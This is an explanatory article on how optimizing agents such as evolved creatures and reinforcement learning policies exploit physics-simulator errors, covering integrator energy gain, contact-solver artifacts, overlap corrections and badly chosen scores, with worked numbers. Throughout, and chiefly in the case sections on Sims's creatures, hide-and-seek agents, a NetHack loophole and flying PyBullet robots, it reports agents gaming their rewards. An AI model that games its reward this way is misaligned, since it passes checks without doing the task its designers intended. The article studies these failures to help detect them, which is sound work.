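# Kinds of physics-simulator error that optimizing agents discover

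## How does a physics simulator work, and how does a search find its mistakes?

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a physical system moves in small time steps. Roboticists use simulators to train robots that would break if they learned by falling over in a laboratory, and artificial-life researchers use them to evolve virtual creatures. Both groups pair the simulator with an optimizer, meaning any search that tries many designs or behaviors and keeps what scores best. Optimizers include simulated evolution; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward; trajectory optimization, which adjusts a whole planned movement at once; and searches in which a language model proposes the candidates.

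Combining simulators with search has produced good robots and also a long series of exploits, which are designs or behaviors whose high scores depend on an error or omission in the simulator. The series began in 1994, when Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures, some of which got their speed from a flaw in the formula that advanced simulated time. Following the simulator through a single step helps show where exploits come from.

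### One pass through the loop

MuJoCo is a physics engine common in reinforcement learning research. The *Computation* chapter of its manual lists the stages of a simulation step in order. The program first computes the position of every body part from the joint angles. It then lists the contacts between bodies that touch or overlap. Next it adds up the forces that act without a command, such as gravity, springs and fluid drag. It converts the agent's commands into forces through the actuators, which are the motors or muscles the agent controls. It then computes the acceleration the bodies would have if none of them were in contact. The contact solver corrects this acceleration by computing the forces that keep solid bodies apart and the friction between them. All these stages treat time as continuous. Only the last stage, the integrator, takes a finite step. It computes the next positions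 and velocities from the present ones and moves the clock forward by the time step, *h*.

In symbols, following Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey of how engines treat contact, the new velocity *v′* and position *q′* come from the old ones by

*M v′ = M v + h (τ − b) + Jᵀλ*

*q′ = q + h v′*

Here *M* contains the masses and inertias, *τ* is the applied forces, and *b* is gravity and the effects of rotation. *λ* is the contact impulses (force multiplied by duration), which *Jᵀ* translates from the contact points to the joints.

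Suppose a 1 kg ball is falling at 3 m/s with its underside 4 mm above the floor, and the time step is 2 ms. The ball touches nothing, so *λ* is zero. Gravity adds 0.02 m/s, the ball moves 6 mm, and it ends the step 2 mm inside the floor. On the next step, the collision stage detects the overlap, and the contact solver has to supply an impulse of about 3.04 newton-seconds just to stop the ball. That is equivalent to a force of 1,520 newtons for 2 ms, on a ball that weighs about 10 newtons. Bodies can sink into each other a little even when a simulator is working correctly, because it checks for contact only at intervals. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that the methods that would prevent this need too much computation for most robotics.

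Steps of a few milliseconds are typical. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits robot benchmarks that advance 2 or 4 ms per step and run tens of steps for each action of the robot's control program. At 2 ms per step, ten seconds of simulated walking takes 5,000 steps.

### What the search does with it

An optimizer receives very little of this information, often just a single number at the end of a trial. It varies the candidates, runs them, and keeps the variations that raised the number. Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that training one controller can take billions of calls to the simulator. If the number measures speed, the procedure can't tell whether a candidate is fast because of a good gait or because of a mistake in the simulator.

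People who build a simulator mostly test it on motions they can picture, such as a box sliding down a ramp or a pendulum swinging. Errors in those motions tend to be small because someone has checked them. An optimizer also tries motions nobody would think of, such as a limb that twitches at every step or a body balanced on one corner. It then returns the highest-scoring candidates, which is where errors that raise a score collect. In an invented example, a simulator tests 100,000 gaits with true speeds between 0 and 1 m/s, but wrongly adds 2 m/s to one gait in 10,000. A designer who checks 100 gaits at random has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A search that ranks all the gaits will put the ten faulty ones first, because each appears faster than any correctly simulated gait.

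The search does not have to find the faulty gait by luck, because a body that benefits slightly from an error leaves more offspring, and some of these benefit more. Selection also discards whatever triggers errors that slow a body down. An inaccuracy that is harmless on average may therefore not be harmless under optimization.

It also follows that a better optimizer may exploit simulator errors that an earlier one missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the dungeon game NetHack, where an agent trained with an extra reward derived from a language model found a loophole that earlier algorithms in the same environment had missed. NetHack is not a physics simulator, but the same reasoning applies. Roboticists still take the problem into account. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for reinforcement learning research, lists the exploitation of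 imperfect dynamics and contact models among the practical limits of training in simulation, and proposes learning directly on the hardware as the way to avoid it.

### Where errors enter

Between a real ball and the computed one lie four translations, and each can go wrong.

The first turns reality into equations, which usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and often leave out the air. For contact, Le Lidec and colleagues set out three laws: bodies push but never pull, and stop pushing once they separate; friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the pressing force; and sliding friction opposes the motion as strongly as that limit allows. Solving all three together is so hard that engines commonly relax one or more of them. MuJoCo, for example, lets a contact keep pushing bodies that are already moving apart. According to its manual, this is closer to how real, slightly soft materials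 behave. A deliberate simplification like this is a modeling approximation.

The second translation replaces continuous time with steps. In the exact solution, a ball dropped from rest falls 44.1 cm in 0.3 seconds. In the loop above, with *h* at 2 ms, it falls 44.4 cm. The 3 mm difference is discretization error, and halving the step halves it.

Third, the computer approximates each quantity with a floating-point number, which has a fixed number of significant digits and a limited range, so nearly every operation rounds its result. Fourth, the people who write the program can introduce implementation bugs, where the code does not do what its designers specified.

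It can be hard to tell which layer an error belongs to. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues recorded, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, and within a single step the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. They traced such ejections to a fixed numerical threshold in the collision code of PhysX, another widely used engine, which made it report a deep overlap between objects that were not in contact. This could count as an error of arithmetic or of code. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. For example, a smaller time step reduces discretization error but does not fix a model that leaves out air.

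This structure is specific to simulators with hand-written physics. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, and it goes wrong in situations that its recordings barely cover. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes walking policies that almost never fell in the network's predictions but fell in all 80 episodes run in an ordinary physics simulator.

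### The energy account

Many exploits amount to getting energy for nothing, and bookkeeping can expose those. Let Δ*E* be the change in a system's energy over some period, counting motion, height and stretched springs. Let *W* be the work that actuators and other outside forces put in, and *D* the energy that friction, damping and impacts dissipate. The energy residual is

*R* = Δ*E* − *W* + *D*

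In correct physics, *R* is zero. If the 1 kg ball hits the floor at 3 m/s and leaves at 2 m/s, it loses 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, which the impact dissipates, so *R* is zero. If it leaves at 3.5 m/s, with no motor and no spring in the floor, it has gained 1.6 joules from no source, and *R* is positive. A simulated creature that could repeat that bounce would gain free energy each time. Sims's swimmers had a similar source of free energy, and a positive *R* would have revealed it.

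MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations for invalid or unacceptably large values and resets the simulation when it finds them. This catches a numerical explosion but misses a ball that wrongly bounces back at 3.5 m/s, because that speed is ordinary. An agent can therefore gain reward from such an error for a whole trial without triggering a reset.

Other exploits leave the energy account balanced, so a zero residual rules out little besides free energy. For example, a ball can pass through a wall at constant speed if the simulator checks for collisions only just before the wall and just after it. The ball has the same energy on both sides, and *W*, *D* and *R* are all zero. In a hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to ride on top of boxes because their actuators could push them along whether or not they stood on the ground. That push is counted as work in *W*, so *R* is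 still zero.

### Exploits and badly chosen scores

Some notorious cases involve no physical error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes one from Sims's work on land creatures, which came before his swimmers. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snakelike motions. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them farther.

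These creatures obeyed the simulated physics. A 10 kg pole 2 m tall, standing upright, has about 98 joules of potential energy. When it topples, that energy becomes motion and then dissipates on the ground, so the residual stays at zero. A real pole would do the same, and a more accurate simulator would have given it about the same score. The mistake was in the score, which measured speed when Sims wanted locomotion. He fixed it without changing the physics, by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

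Fixing a scoring rule can take more than one attempt. Lehman and colleagues also describe how Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved, so he instead scored the height of whichever block had started lowest. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and tipped over, which lifted the foot high in the air. The scores were nearly ten times better, but the creatures still weren't jumping, and their movement obeyed the laws of mechanics.

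A rough way to tell a flawed score from an exploited simulator error is to rerun the winning behavior under exact physics that accounts for everything the behavior would really require, and see whether it still wins. Falling over still wins, so the fault lies in the score. Sims's twitching swimmers would slow down, which means they were exploiting the simulator.

Dharna and colleagues draw a similar line between flawed rewards and flawed environments, and they call the boundary fuzzy, with reason. In an early version of the hide-and-seek world, which had no outer edge, the hiding team picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers changed both the environment, by fencing in the arena, and the reward, by adding a penalty for leaving it. The humanoid that Dharna and colleagues describe, which slid along on its hips, seems to me another case where the boundary is fuzzy.

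They count it among the exploits of a hand-written engine, but they describe no physical error. The researchers had removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped, and the robot moved in a way the rule had forbidden.

### The recorded cases and their bias

Much of what people know about exploits comes from two collections of anecdotes. For the first, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers who work with simulated evolution, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes with the contributors as co-authors. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups: badly specified scores, bugs that evolution uncovered, solutions better than anyone expected, and parallels with biology. Only the second group deals mainly with faulty software, and even some of those entries concern board and arcade games.

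Dharna and colleagues present their 26 anecdotes as a sequel that covers machine learning in general. Researchers newly supplied 16 of them, and the other 10 come from interviews, papers and other public accounts by the people involved. Most have nothing to do with mechanics. Among the 26, hide-and-seek is the clearest case of flawed hand-written physics. The two collections are not independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both.

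First-hand accounts like these are good evidence that a given exploit happened and of how it worked, but they cannot be used to estimate how often exploits occur. Nobody counted the runs without exploits, and the editors chose stories for their surprise; Lehman and colleagues describe their own selection as a "greatest hits". Underreporting biases the record in the other direction. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, so most incidents are never published. An exploit that looks like a plausible gait may never seem worth reporting. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common, which may well be right, but they leave measuring how common to a future survey.

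Logging every physics step makes it possible to measure how often simulator errors occur. Zhou and colleagues did this in their robot tests and found that, for one control program, 40 of its 44 failures on five container tasks included an unphysical ejection like that of the can, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. These ejections were accidents that mostly lowered the robot's score, and no optimizer was searching for them. Counting exploits in the same way would require logging every step during training, which would add a lot of computing time. In one engine, the monitor adds at least 7.5 ms to each step, or about 87 days over a billion steps run in sequence.

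## How can a time-stepping formula create energy?

The integrator, the last stage of each simulation step, can create energy even when every force is correct and the code has no bugs. A mass on a spring shows this.

### A spring that gains energy at every step

Let *x* be the distance of the mass from its resting point and *v* its velocity. The spring pulls it back with an acceleration of *w*²*x*, where *w* is the angular frequency in radians per second. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, assumes that the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step hold for the whole step:

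*x′ = x + h v*

*v′ = v − h w² x*

The energy of a mass *m* on this spring is *E* = ½*m*(*v*² + *w*²*x*²). Putting the new values into this expression produces two terms in *xv*, which cancel, and leaves

*E′ = E (1 + (hw)²)*

In the true motion, *E* is constant, but explicit Euler increases it at every step, wherever the mass is and whichever way it is moving. In a plot of *wx* against *v*, the true motion follows a circle, while each explicit Euler step follows a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it, where *E* is larger.

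The energy grows faster at higher frequencies. With a step of 0.01 s and *w* = 1 rad/s, about one cycle every six seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0001, so it grows by 1% over 100 steps. With *w* = 20 rad/s, about three cycles a second, the factor is 1.04, and the energy grows about 50-fold over 100 steps. Someone who tests the simulator on a slowly swinging pendulum sees a 1% error and reasonably accepts it. Even with the step halved, the fast spring's energy still grows about sevenfold in a second.

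### Sims's swimmers

Karl Sims's creatures found this error while evolving to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used a "simple Euler method", presumably the explicit one, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when motion was faster. Some creatures exploited this by evolving to twitch small body parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

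A muscle is not a spring, but a similar calculation applies to it. When a force *F* acts on a mass *m* for one step of explicit Euler, the kinetic energy changes by

*F h v + (hF)² / 2m*

The first term is the work the force does over the distance *hv* that the mass moves. The second term has no physical source. It is positive whether the force pushes forward or backward, so a limb that a muscle jerks back and forth gains this extra energy in both directions. The term also grows with the square of the force and shrinks with the mass, so light limbs gain more. A 10-newton muscle adds 0.05 joules of this energy to a 0.1 kg flipper every 10 ms step, or 5 watts. The same muscle adds half a watt to a 1 kg flipper.

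Sims's rule for muscle strength may have further increased the advantage of small limbs. In the version he published, a joint's strength depended on the maximum cross-section of the two parts it connected, so a tiny flipper on a large body could have a muscle sized for the body. That version also used a better integrator, a Runge-Kutta method that evaluates the forces several times per step and estimates its own error. The account of the swimmers doesn't include measured speeds or energies, so nobody can say how much free energy the creatures got.

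Fast twitching still appears in current work, though its cause can differ. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a simulated racing agent that exploited inaccuracies in the physics engine to jump instantly between its steering limits without any disadvantage. Penalizing that oscillation eliminated the slaloming on the physical car. The jumps may have come more from a missing limit on the steering motor than from the integrator.

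### How an agent raises its own frequency

The optimizer usually cannot change the time step, although in some simulators the body affects it. Changing *w* is easier. For a joint, *w* is the square root of the ratio of stiffness to moment of inertia, which measures how hard the limb is to turn.

In many simulated robots, the stiffness comes from a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which applies one torque proportional to the distance from a target angle and another that resists motion. *Control Gain Tuning (Discrete-Time)*, a guide to the DART robotics engine, gives the gain for the first torque as *I w²*, where *I* is the moment of inertia. A limb with an *I* of 0.03 kg·m² and a gain of 3 newton-meters per radian therefore has a *w* of 10 rad/s. If evolution halves every dimension of the limb but keeps the gain the same, the mass falls to an eighth and the squared length to a quarter,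 so *I* falls to 1/32 and *w* rises to about 57 rad/s. With a time step of 0.01 s, explicit Euler would then add 32% to the energy at every step, up from 1%.

A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed body has fewer options, but it can fold a limb to reduce its inertia, or vary its torques to act like a stiff spring. NVIDIA lists both stiff PD controllers and neural policies that produce large efforts as cases where its default step of 1/60 s may be too coarse. Its advice includes adding inertia to each joint, which lowers *w*. Real motors with high gear ratios also add such inertia, so this remedy makes the simulation more realistic too.

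Tim Taylor and Colm Massey ran into the problem in 1999 and 2000, when they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. They report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that they replaced Sims's direct muscle forces with PD controllers, and that useful movements evolved much faster. They generally used a time step of 0.05 s. Although Taylor and Massey limited the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for that step. Numerical errors built up until the constraint solver failed and the body parts flew off in random directions.

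Taylor and Massey responded by counting the engine's warnings and ending a creature's trial if the count exceeded a threshold or the creature reached very high velocities. Like MuJoCo's automatic resets, these checks catch explosions but not modest gains of energy. They later tried other engines, found weaknesses in all of them, and concluded that any evolutionary system of this kind would probably need similar checks.

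### When damping becomes an engine

Adding damping seems the obvious cure, since a damper removes energy from whatever moves. It pushes against the motion with a force *cv*, where *c* is the damping coefficient. If the program computes that force from the velocity at the start of the step, the new velocity is

*v′ = (1 − hc/m) v*

With a time step *h* of 0.01 s and a damping coefficient *c* of 10 newton-seconds per meter, a 1 kg limb loses 10% of its speed in a step, which is close to the exact answer. A 0.1 kg limb stops in one step. For a 0.04 kg limb, *hc/m* is 2.5, so *v′* is −1.5*v*, which means the limb reverses direction and moves 50% faster. Its kinetic energy grows by a factor of 2.25 at every step, and a speed of 0.1 m/s becomes 5.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. The limb gains energy whenever *hc/m* is above 2. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction at each step but still slows down.

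Computing the damping from the velocity at the end of the step gives *v′ = v / (1 + hc/m)*, which slows the limb however large the step is. Engines do this for some forces but not others. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the default integrator treats joint damping this way but not the surrounding fluid's viscosity. A very light swimmer in a thick fluid could therefore still cross the threshold. PhysX 4 had a similar division. In the forum thread *Physx 4 Aerodynamic simulation stability (diverging)*, Gianluca asked how to stabilize an aerodynamic simulation without a much smaller step. The reply was that PhysX uses its semi-implicit method only for constraint forces, such as contacts and joints, and simple explicit Euler steps for external forces.

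The controller can reintroduce the problem even when the engine handles damping well. The documentation of mujocolab, robot-control software built on MuJoCo, warns that controllers that compute torques outside the engine may be less stable, especially with high damping gains, because the integrator cannot account for how those torques change with velocity.

A badly specified damper can also add energy. Since April 2026, MuJoCo users have been able to define damping as a polynomial in the velocity. With the wrong coefficients, the force points in the direction of motion and adds energy at any step size, and MuJoCo does not check for this.

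### Two other Euler formulas

Semi-implicit Euler makes one change to the explicit formula. It updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the new velocity, as the loop for the falling ball did:

*v′ = v − h w² x*

*x′ = x + h v′*

As long as *hw* is below 2, the steady growth disappears. The energy still rises and falls within each cycle, because the formula exactly preserves a slightly different quantity, but the errors do not accumulate. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the energy grows without limit. MuJoCo gives the same limit on *hw* for its models, with *w* as the highest natural frequency in the model. That allows frequencies up to about 160 cycles a second at MuJoCo's default step of 2 ms, and up to about 19 at a step of 1/60 s.

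Implicit Euler goes further and computes the spring's force at the end of the step, from the new position:

*v′ = v − h w² x′*

*x′ = x + h v′*

Implicit Euler is explicit Euler run backward in time, so each step divides the energy by 1 + (*hw*)² instead of multiplying by it. Engineers like the formula for stiff systems because it never blows up, but it removes energy from motion that should continue forever. The table compares the three formulas at a step of 0.01 s.

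| Formula | Energy after 1 s, *w* = 1 rad/s | Energy after 1 s, *w* = 20 rad/s | Each step at *w* = 250 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1% more | about 50 times the start | grows 7.25-fold |
| Semi-implicit Euler | within about 0.5% of the start | between 9% less and 11% more | grows about 16-fold |
| Implicit Euler | 1% less | about 2% of the start | falls to about a seventh |

An agent can use this energy loss to brake. Suppose a 5 kg robot lands from a jump at 3 m/s, carrying 22.5 joules, and stiffens its legs so that they bounce at 20 rad/s. With implicit Euler and a 0.01 s step, half of the bouncing energy disappears in about 0.18 s, without a damper and without the motors having to absorb it. A real robot with the same legs would keep bouncing. The energy residual would be negative, but a score that penalizes motor effort would not count this braking. This example follows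 from the formula rather than from an observed case. The braking would be hard to notice, since a robot that settles quickly looks well controlled.

### What current engines use

None of the main engines simulates whole robots with plain explicit Euler by default. MuJoCo does not offer it, on the grounds that semi-implicit Euler is strictly better and is standard in physics simulation. MuJoCo's default is semi-implicit Euler with implicit joint damping, though its manual now recommends a variant called implicitfast for most models. Implicitfast also implicitly treats most other forces that depend on velocity, but not those that arise when linked bodies rotate.

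Newton, a newer engine that can run MuJoCo's solver, makes implicitfast the default, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* gives stability on stiff systems as the reason. Genesis defaults to an approximate version of implicitfast and takes steps of 10 ms, five times as long as MuJoCo's. According to NVIDIA, PhysX computes the force of joint motors from the position and velocity at the end of the step, which amounts to implicit Euler. A stiff joint in PhysX should therefore tend to lose energy where the same joint under explicit Euler would gain it, so an exploit that gains speed in one engine may lose speed in another.

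Better default integrators still don't prevent every energy error. MuJoCo's manual gives the example of a complicated pendulum that should conserve energy. The simulation quickly diverges with the default integrator or implicitfast, and it loses energy with the fully velocity-implicit integrator. Only the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method conserves energy well. The stability limit for a single spring does not apply to this pendulum, because the forces between its rotating links depend on how fast they turn.

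MuJoCo's *Changelog* records three attempts in 2026 to deal with a similar problem in spinning objects. Fast-spinning bodies of uneven shape can gain energy when the integrator computes their rotational forces from the old velocity. In April the developers added a midpoint method that conserved the kinetic energy of a freely spinning body almost perfectly. In May they restricted it because it held outside forces constant during each step, which created energy in fluids and in the presence of contacts, the settings where robots work. In July they replaced it with a method that stops the gain but mildly damps tumbling. The changelog doesn't mention any agent that exploited the error.

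In September 2026, MuJoCo added a "discrete" integrator that also treats springs and position controllers implicitly, so they stay stable at time steps far beyond the usual limit. It has some of implicit Euler's energy loss and, according to the manual, slightly more damping than implicitfast.

Some standard benchmarks also still use coarse time steps. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) tried to recover the laws a simulator obeys from recordings of its motion. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a default step of 0.2 s, their diagnostic exposed a limit set by the integrator's drift. They also found that faults in the integrator or step size leave geometric rules intact. A pendulum that is gaining energy still has links of the right length that meet at the right joints, so checking its shape would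 not reveal the fault.

### The robots that learned to fly

Users of PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet physics engine, have reported free energy. On its forum, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, described training a simulated humanoid with a curiosity-driven version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The humanoid learned to fly, and the post linked to a video. The curiosity reward may have helped, because it favors unfamiliar situations and a simulator error can produce many of them.

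Two other users replied that they had similar problems. One was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it also learned to fly, apparently by using its actuators to overcome gravity. The other, who did not mention any training, had a robot that shot into the air whenever it began to fall over. If the same fault caused this, it did not need an optimizer to trigger it.

Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, answered that the humanoid could have issues "if you are not careful". He said the cause might be joints hitting their limits, excessive forces or torques, too large a time step, or something else, and suggested smaller torques and a smaller step. Nobody in the thread reported trying either or posted a log of forces or energy, so while the reports are good evidence that simulated robots flew, they are weak evidence about why.

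The kind of energy growth Sims's swimmers used would not by itself explain sustained flight. When two body parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, explicit Euler can add energy to both, but their total momentum stays the same. A robot that gains energy in its legs could kick the ground and jump unrealistically high, but gravity would bring it back down. To hover or keep climbing, it would need an upward push from something outside its body, or an error that breaks the balance of momentum, such as a faulty correction at a joint limit. The posts do not make clear whether the robots stayed in the air or only jumped very high. Rerunning the same behavior at half the step would be a useful first test, since an integrator's error should shrink.

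*EC surprising us again* (2026), from the University of Tsukuba, describes a more recent case in which a student evolved soft robots with a genetic algorithm. The best score rose over the generations and leveled off, as it would in a healthy run. The student's supervisor asked for a video of the best robot, which showed it using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post does not identify the bug, so the same question remains open.

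## Why do simulated objects in contact fly apart, hover or stick?

Contact errors can throw a robot into the air even when the integrator is accurate. At every step, the contact solver has to find forces that simultaneously satisfy the three contact laws, or the relaxed versions that most engines use. It has no formula for these forces as simple as the one for a spring.

### The three laws in symbols

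At a single contact point, let *s* be the gap between two surfaces at the start of a step, negative when they overlap. Let *vₙ* be the speed at which they separate at the end of the step, and *vₜ* the velocity at which they slide. The contact impulse has a part *λₙ* that pushes the surfaces apart and a part *λₜ* that acts along them as friction. This notation is adapted from *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026).

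The Signorini condition is the law that bodies push but never pull:

*λₙ ≥ 0,  s + h vₙ ≥ 0,  λₙ (s + h vₙ) = 0*

The middle inequality means that the surfaces can't overlap at the end of the step. The product condition requires at least one factor to be zero, so a contact pushes only if the surfaces are exactly touching when the step ends.

Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the pressing force, where *μ* is the friction coefficient:

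*|λₜ| ≤ μ λₙ*

The maximum dissipation principle applies when the surfaces slide. Friction then points straight against the motion and reaches the Coulomb limit, which removes energy as fast as that limit allows:

*λₜ = −μ λₙ vₜ / |vₜ|*

A 1 kg box weighs about 10 newtons, so on a floor with *μ* = 0.5, friction can exert at most about 5 newtons on it. If someone pushes the box sideways with 3 newtons, friction cancels the push and the box stays put. If the push is 8 newtons, friction can't cancel all of it, and the box accelerates at about 3 m/s².

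A spring's length determines its force, but a resting box's position does not determine the friction on it, which could be up to 5 newtons in any direction. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the graphs of these laws as infinitely steep. Each contact can separate, stick or slide. Which of these happens depends on the velocities, which in turn depend on the forces the solver is computing. Ten contacts have 59,049 combinations of these outcomes, and a force at one contact changes the velocities at others. According to Beker and colleagues, no known algorithm solves the exact problem in polynomial time, and some contact problems have no solution or several.

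### What each engine gives up

The table follows the classification by Beker and colleagues, who warn that every engine customizes its method and that their matches are approximate.

| Change to the laws | Engines | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friction limit simplified to a pyramid | PhysX, ODE, DART, one of Bullet's methods | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| Signorini condition altered for sliding contacts | Chrono | Objects hover while they slide |
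| Signorini condition altered, and contacts softened | MuJoCo, Drake | Hovering, sinking under load, slow creep |
| None | Kamino, Simple, Dojo, Siconos | Harder to solve, with weaker guarantees that the solver converges |

Sources disagree about RaiSim, an engine for legged robots. Beker and colleagues class it with the exact engines, while Le Lidec and colleagues find that it satisfies the Signorini condition and Coulomb's law but not maximum dissipation. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt RaiSim's closed-source solver to study it, so their description probably deserves more weight.

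The pyramid replaces a circular limit on friction with a polygon, usually a square. For the box above, a square limit allows 5 newtons of friction along either axis but about 7.1 newtons along the diagonals. A robot could therefore get 41% more grip by pushing off diagonally. An optimizer scored on speed might turn the robot's gait to that angle, although this is inferred from the geometry and is not a reported exploit.

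### Hovering and creeping

Chrono, MuJoCo and Drake alter the Signorini condition to make the problem convex, which means that any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. Standard methods solve such problems reliably. In the basic version, the requirement *s + h vₙ ≥ 0* becomes

*s + h vₙ ≥ h μ |vₜ|*

with equality whenever the contact pushes. For a box sliding at a constant height, *vₙ* is zero, so the gap is

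*s = h μ |vₜ|*

With a step of 4 ms, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the box slides 2 mm above the floor, yet the floor still supports and slows it. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin, 2024) describes the same effect as a boundary layer that grows with the time step and the sliding speed. The gap disappears when the box stops. MuJoCo uses a softer correction than this basic version, so its gap will differ.

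Two millimeters is small, and Le Lidec and colleagues report that researchers still debate whether the effect matters for robotics. They also point out that the upward contact force can do positive work during sliding, which the exact laws do not allow on a fixed floor. Suppose a box touches the floor while moving sideways at 1 m/s with no downward speed. If we ignore rotation, the box leaves the floor at about 0.4 m/s under the altered condition and hops about 8 mm, because the contact turns part of its sideways motion into upward motion. The box loses energy overall, so a check for energy gains would miss the hop, but a search that rewards height could still favor creatures that skid.

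Softening contacts causes a different error. MuJoCo and Drake add a term that makes the solution unique and lets a contact give way a little under load. Beker and colleagues show that this term removes true static friction, because the formula produces a friction force only if something is moving or accelerating. A pen held between two simulated fingers slides slowly downward however hard the fingers press. A robot trained with this simulated pen could learn to keep adjusting a grip that would hold the pen still in reality.

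### Removing an overlap in one step

When two bodies already overlap, the Signorini condition requires the solver to separate them by the end of the step. For an overlap of depth *d*, this takes a speed of

*d / h*

If a simulator removes a 21.5 mm overlap in one 4 ms step, the objects separate at 5.4 m/s. Halving the step to 2 ms doubles the speed to 10.8 m/s, even though a smaller step usually reduces an integrator's error.

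Ordinary collisions rarely cause trouble, because a body can sink no farther in one step than it moves in that step. A ball falling at 3 m/s sinks at most 6 mm in a 2 ms step, so the correction cannot exceed 3 m/s. Trouble comes from overlaps that the latest movement did not create. A designer may place two objects inside each other, a heavy body may press into a light one over several steps, or the collision code may report an overlap that does not exist.

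Such a correction can create a lot of energy. Lifting a 10 g can by 21.5 mm takes about 0.002 joules, but at 5.4 m/s the can has about 0.14 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 70 times as much. No actuator supplied the extra energy, so the energy residual is positive. The soft robots that Lehman and colleagues describe vibrating across the ground got their energy from this kind of correction.

Engines soften the push in several ways. ODE and Bullet remove only a set fraction of the overlap per step. With a fraction of 0.2, the bodies with the 21.5 mm overlap separate at 1.1 m/s instead of 5.4 m/s. MuJoCo treats the overlap like a compressed spring with a damper and spreads the correction over several steps, while PhysX lets users cap the separation speed. Beker and colleagues call the choice a matter of engineering design. A gentler correction leaves the bodies inside each other for longer.

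Few researchers report how deep the overlaps get. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands and found that the researchers who did report a depth had not measured it in the physics simulation that produced the motion. They typically checked a planned grasp before running it. A hand that learned to hold an object by sinking its fingers into the object could pass such a check.

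### Sims's jumpers

The best-known contact exploit comes from Karl Sims's work in 1994. When he evolved creatures to jump, some found a bug in the code that detected collisions and responded to them. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature could launch itself unrealistically high by striking the corners of two of its own body parts together in a particular way. Sims fixed the bug, and his creatures then evolved other ways of moving.

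Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, gave a different account in 1999. In her version, the creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, and the bug was in how the simulated world conserved momentum. She does not mention corners or jumping.

The two accounts could describe the same bug. If the collision code pushed one limb harder than the other, momentum would not be conserved, and the creature could move in any direction, including up. But a creature on the ground could also jump if the code pushed both limbs apart equally but too hard. That would drive the lower limb into the ground, and the ground would push the whole body up. In that case the bug would have created energy but still conserved momentum.

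The account by Lehman and colleagues is the better authority on what happened because Sims co-wrote it, though it appeared 26 years after the event. Hayles wrote much closer to the time, but as an outsider. Neither account includes a jump height or the code, so the exact fault is unknown, and the paddles may have been a separate exploit.

Corners are a plausible place for such a fault, because a small rotation can completely change the direction of the push when two corners meet, whereas the direction is obvious between two flat faces. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of eight common methods for generating contact points gave correct results in every test. Hide-and-seek agents also exploited contact by pushing ramps through walls.

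### A can that leaves its basket

The clearest modern evidence on contact errors comes from SimuGuard, the auditing tool behind an October 2026 study in which Zhou and colleagues recorded a can flying out of a basket at 22 m/s. The tool attaches to five robot benchmarks (RoboTwin, RoboLab, RoboDojo, LIBERO and RoboCasa). These test policies, the trained networks that control a robot, on household tasks such as stacking bowls.

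SimuGuard records motor commands, every object's position and speed, and all contacts at each physics step, so it can rebuild the scene and repeat an episode bit for bit. Zhou and colleagues used this to replay episodes unchanged until shortly before an ejection, then change a single physics setting. Any difference in the outcome had to come from that setting.

The detector flags an object if it has touched something in the last 40 ms and its velocity then changes by at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4 ms step. The object must also exceed 0.5 m/s and travel at least 4 cm. The detector discards an event if a fall from the same height would explain the speed, or if the robot was pushing a container that carried the object along.

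Zhou and colleagues found 99 ejections by LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, on a task that involved placing a can in a basket. PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the basket. In the 35 episodes that they traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were actually a median of 15 mm apart. The can's speed typically changed by 4.36 m/s, somewhat less than the 5.4 m/s that would result from removing the whole reported overlap in one time step.

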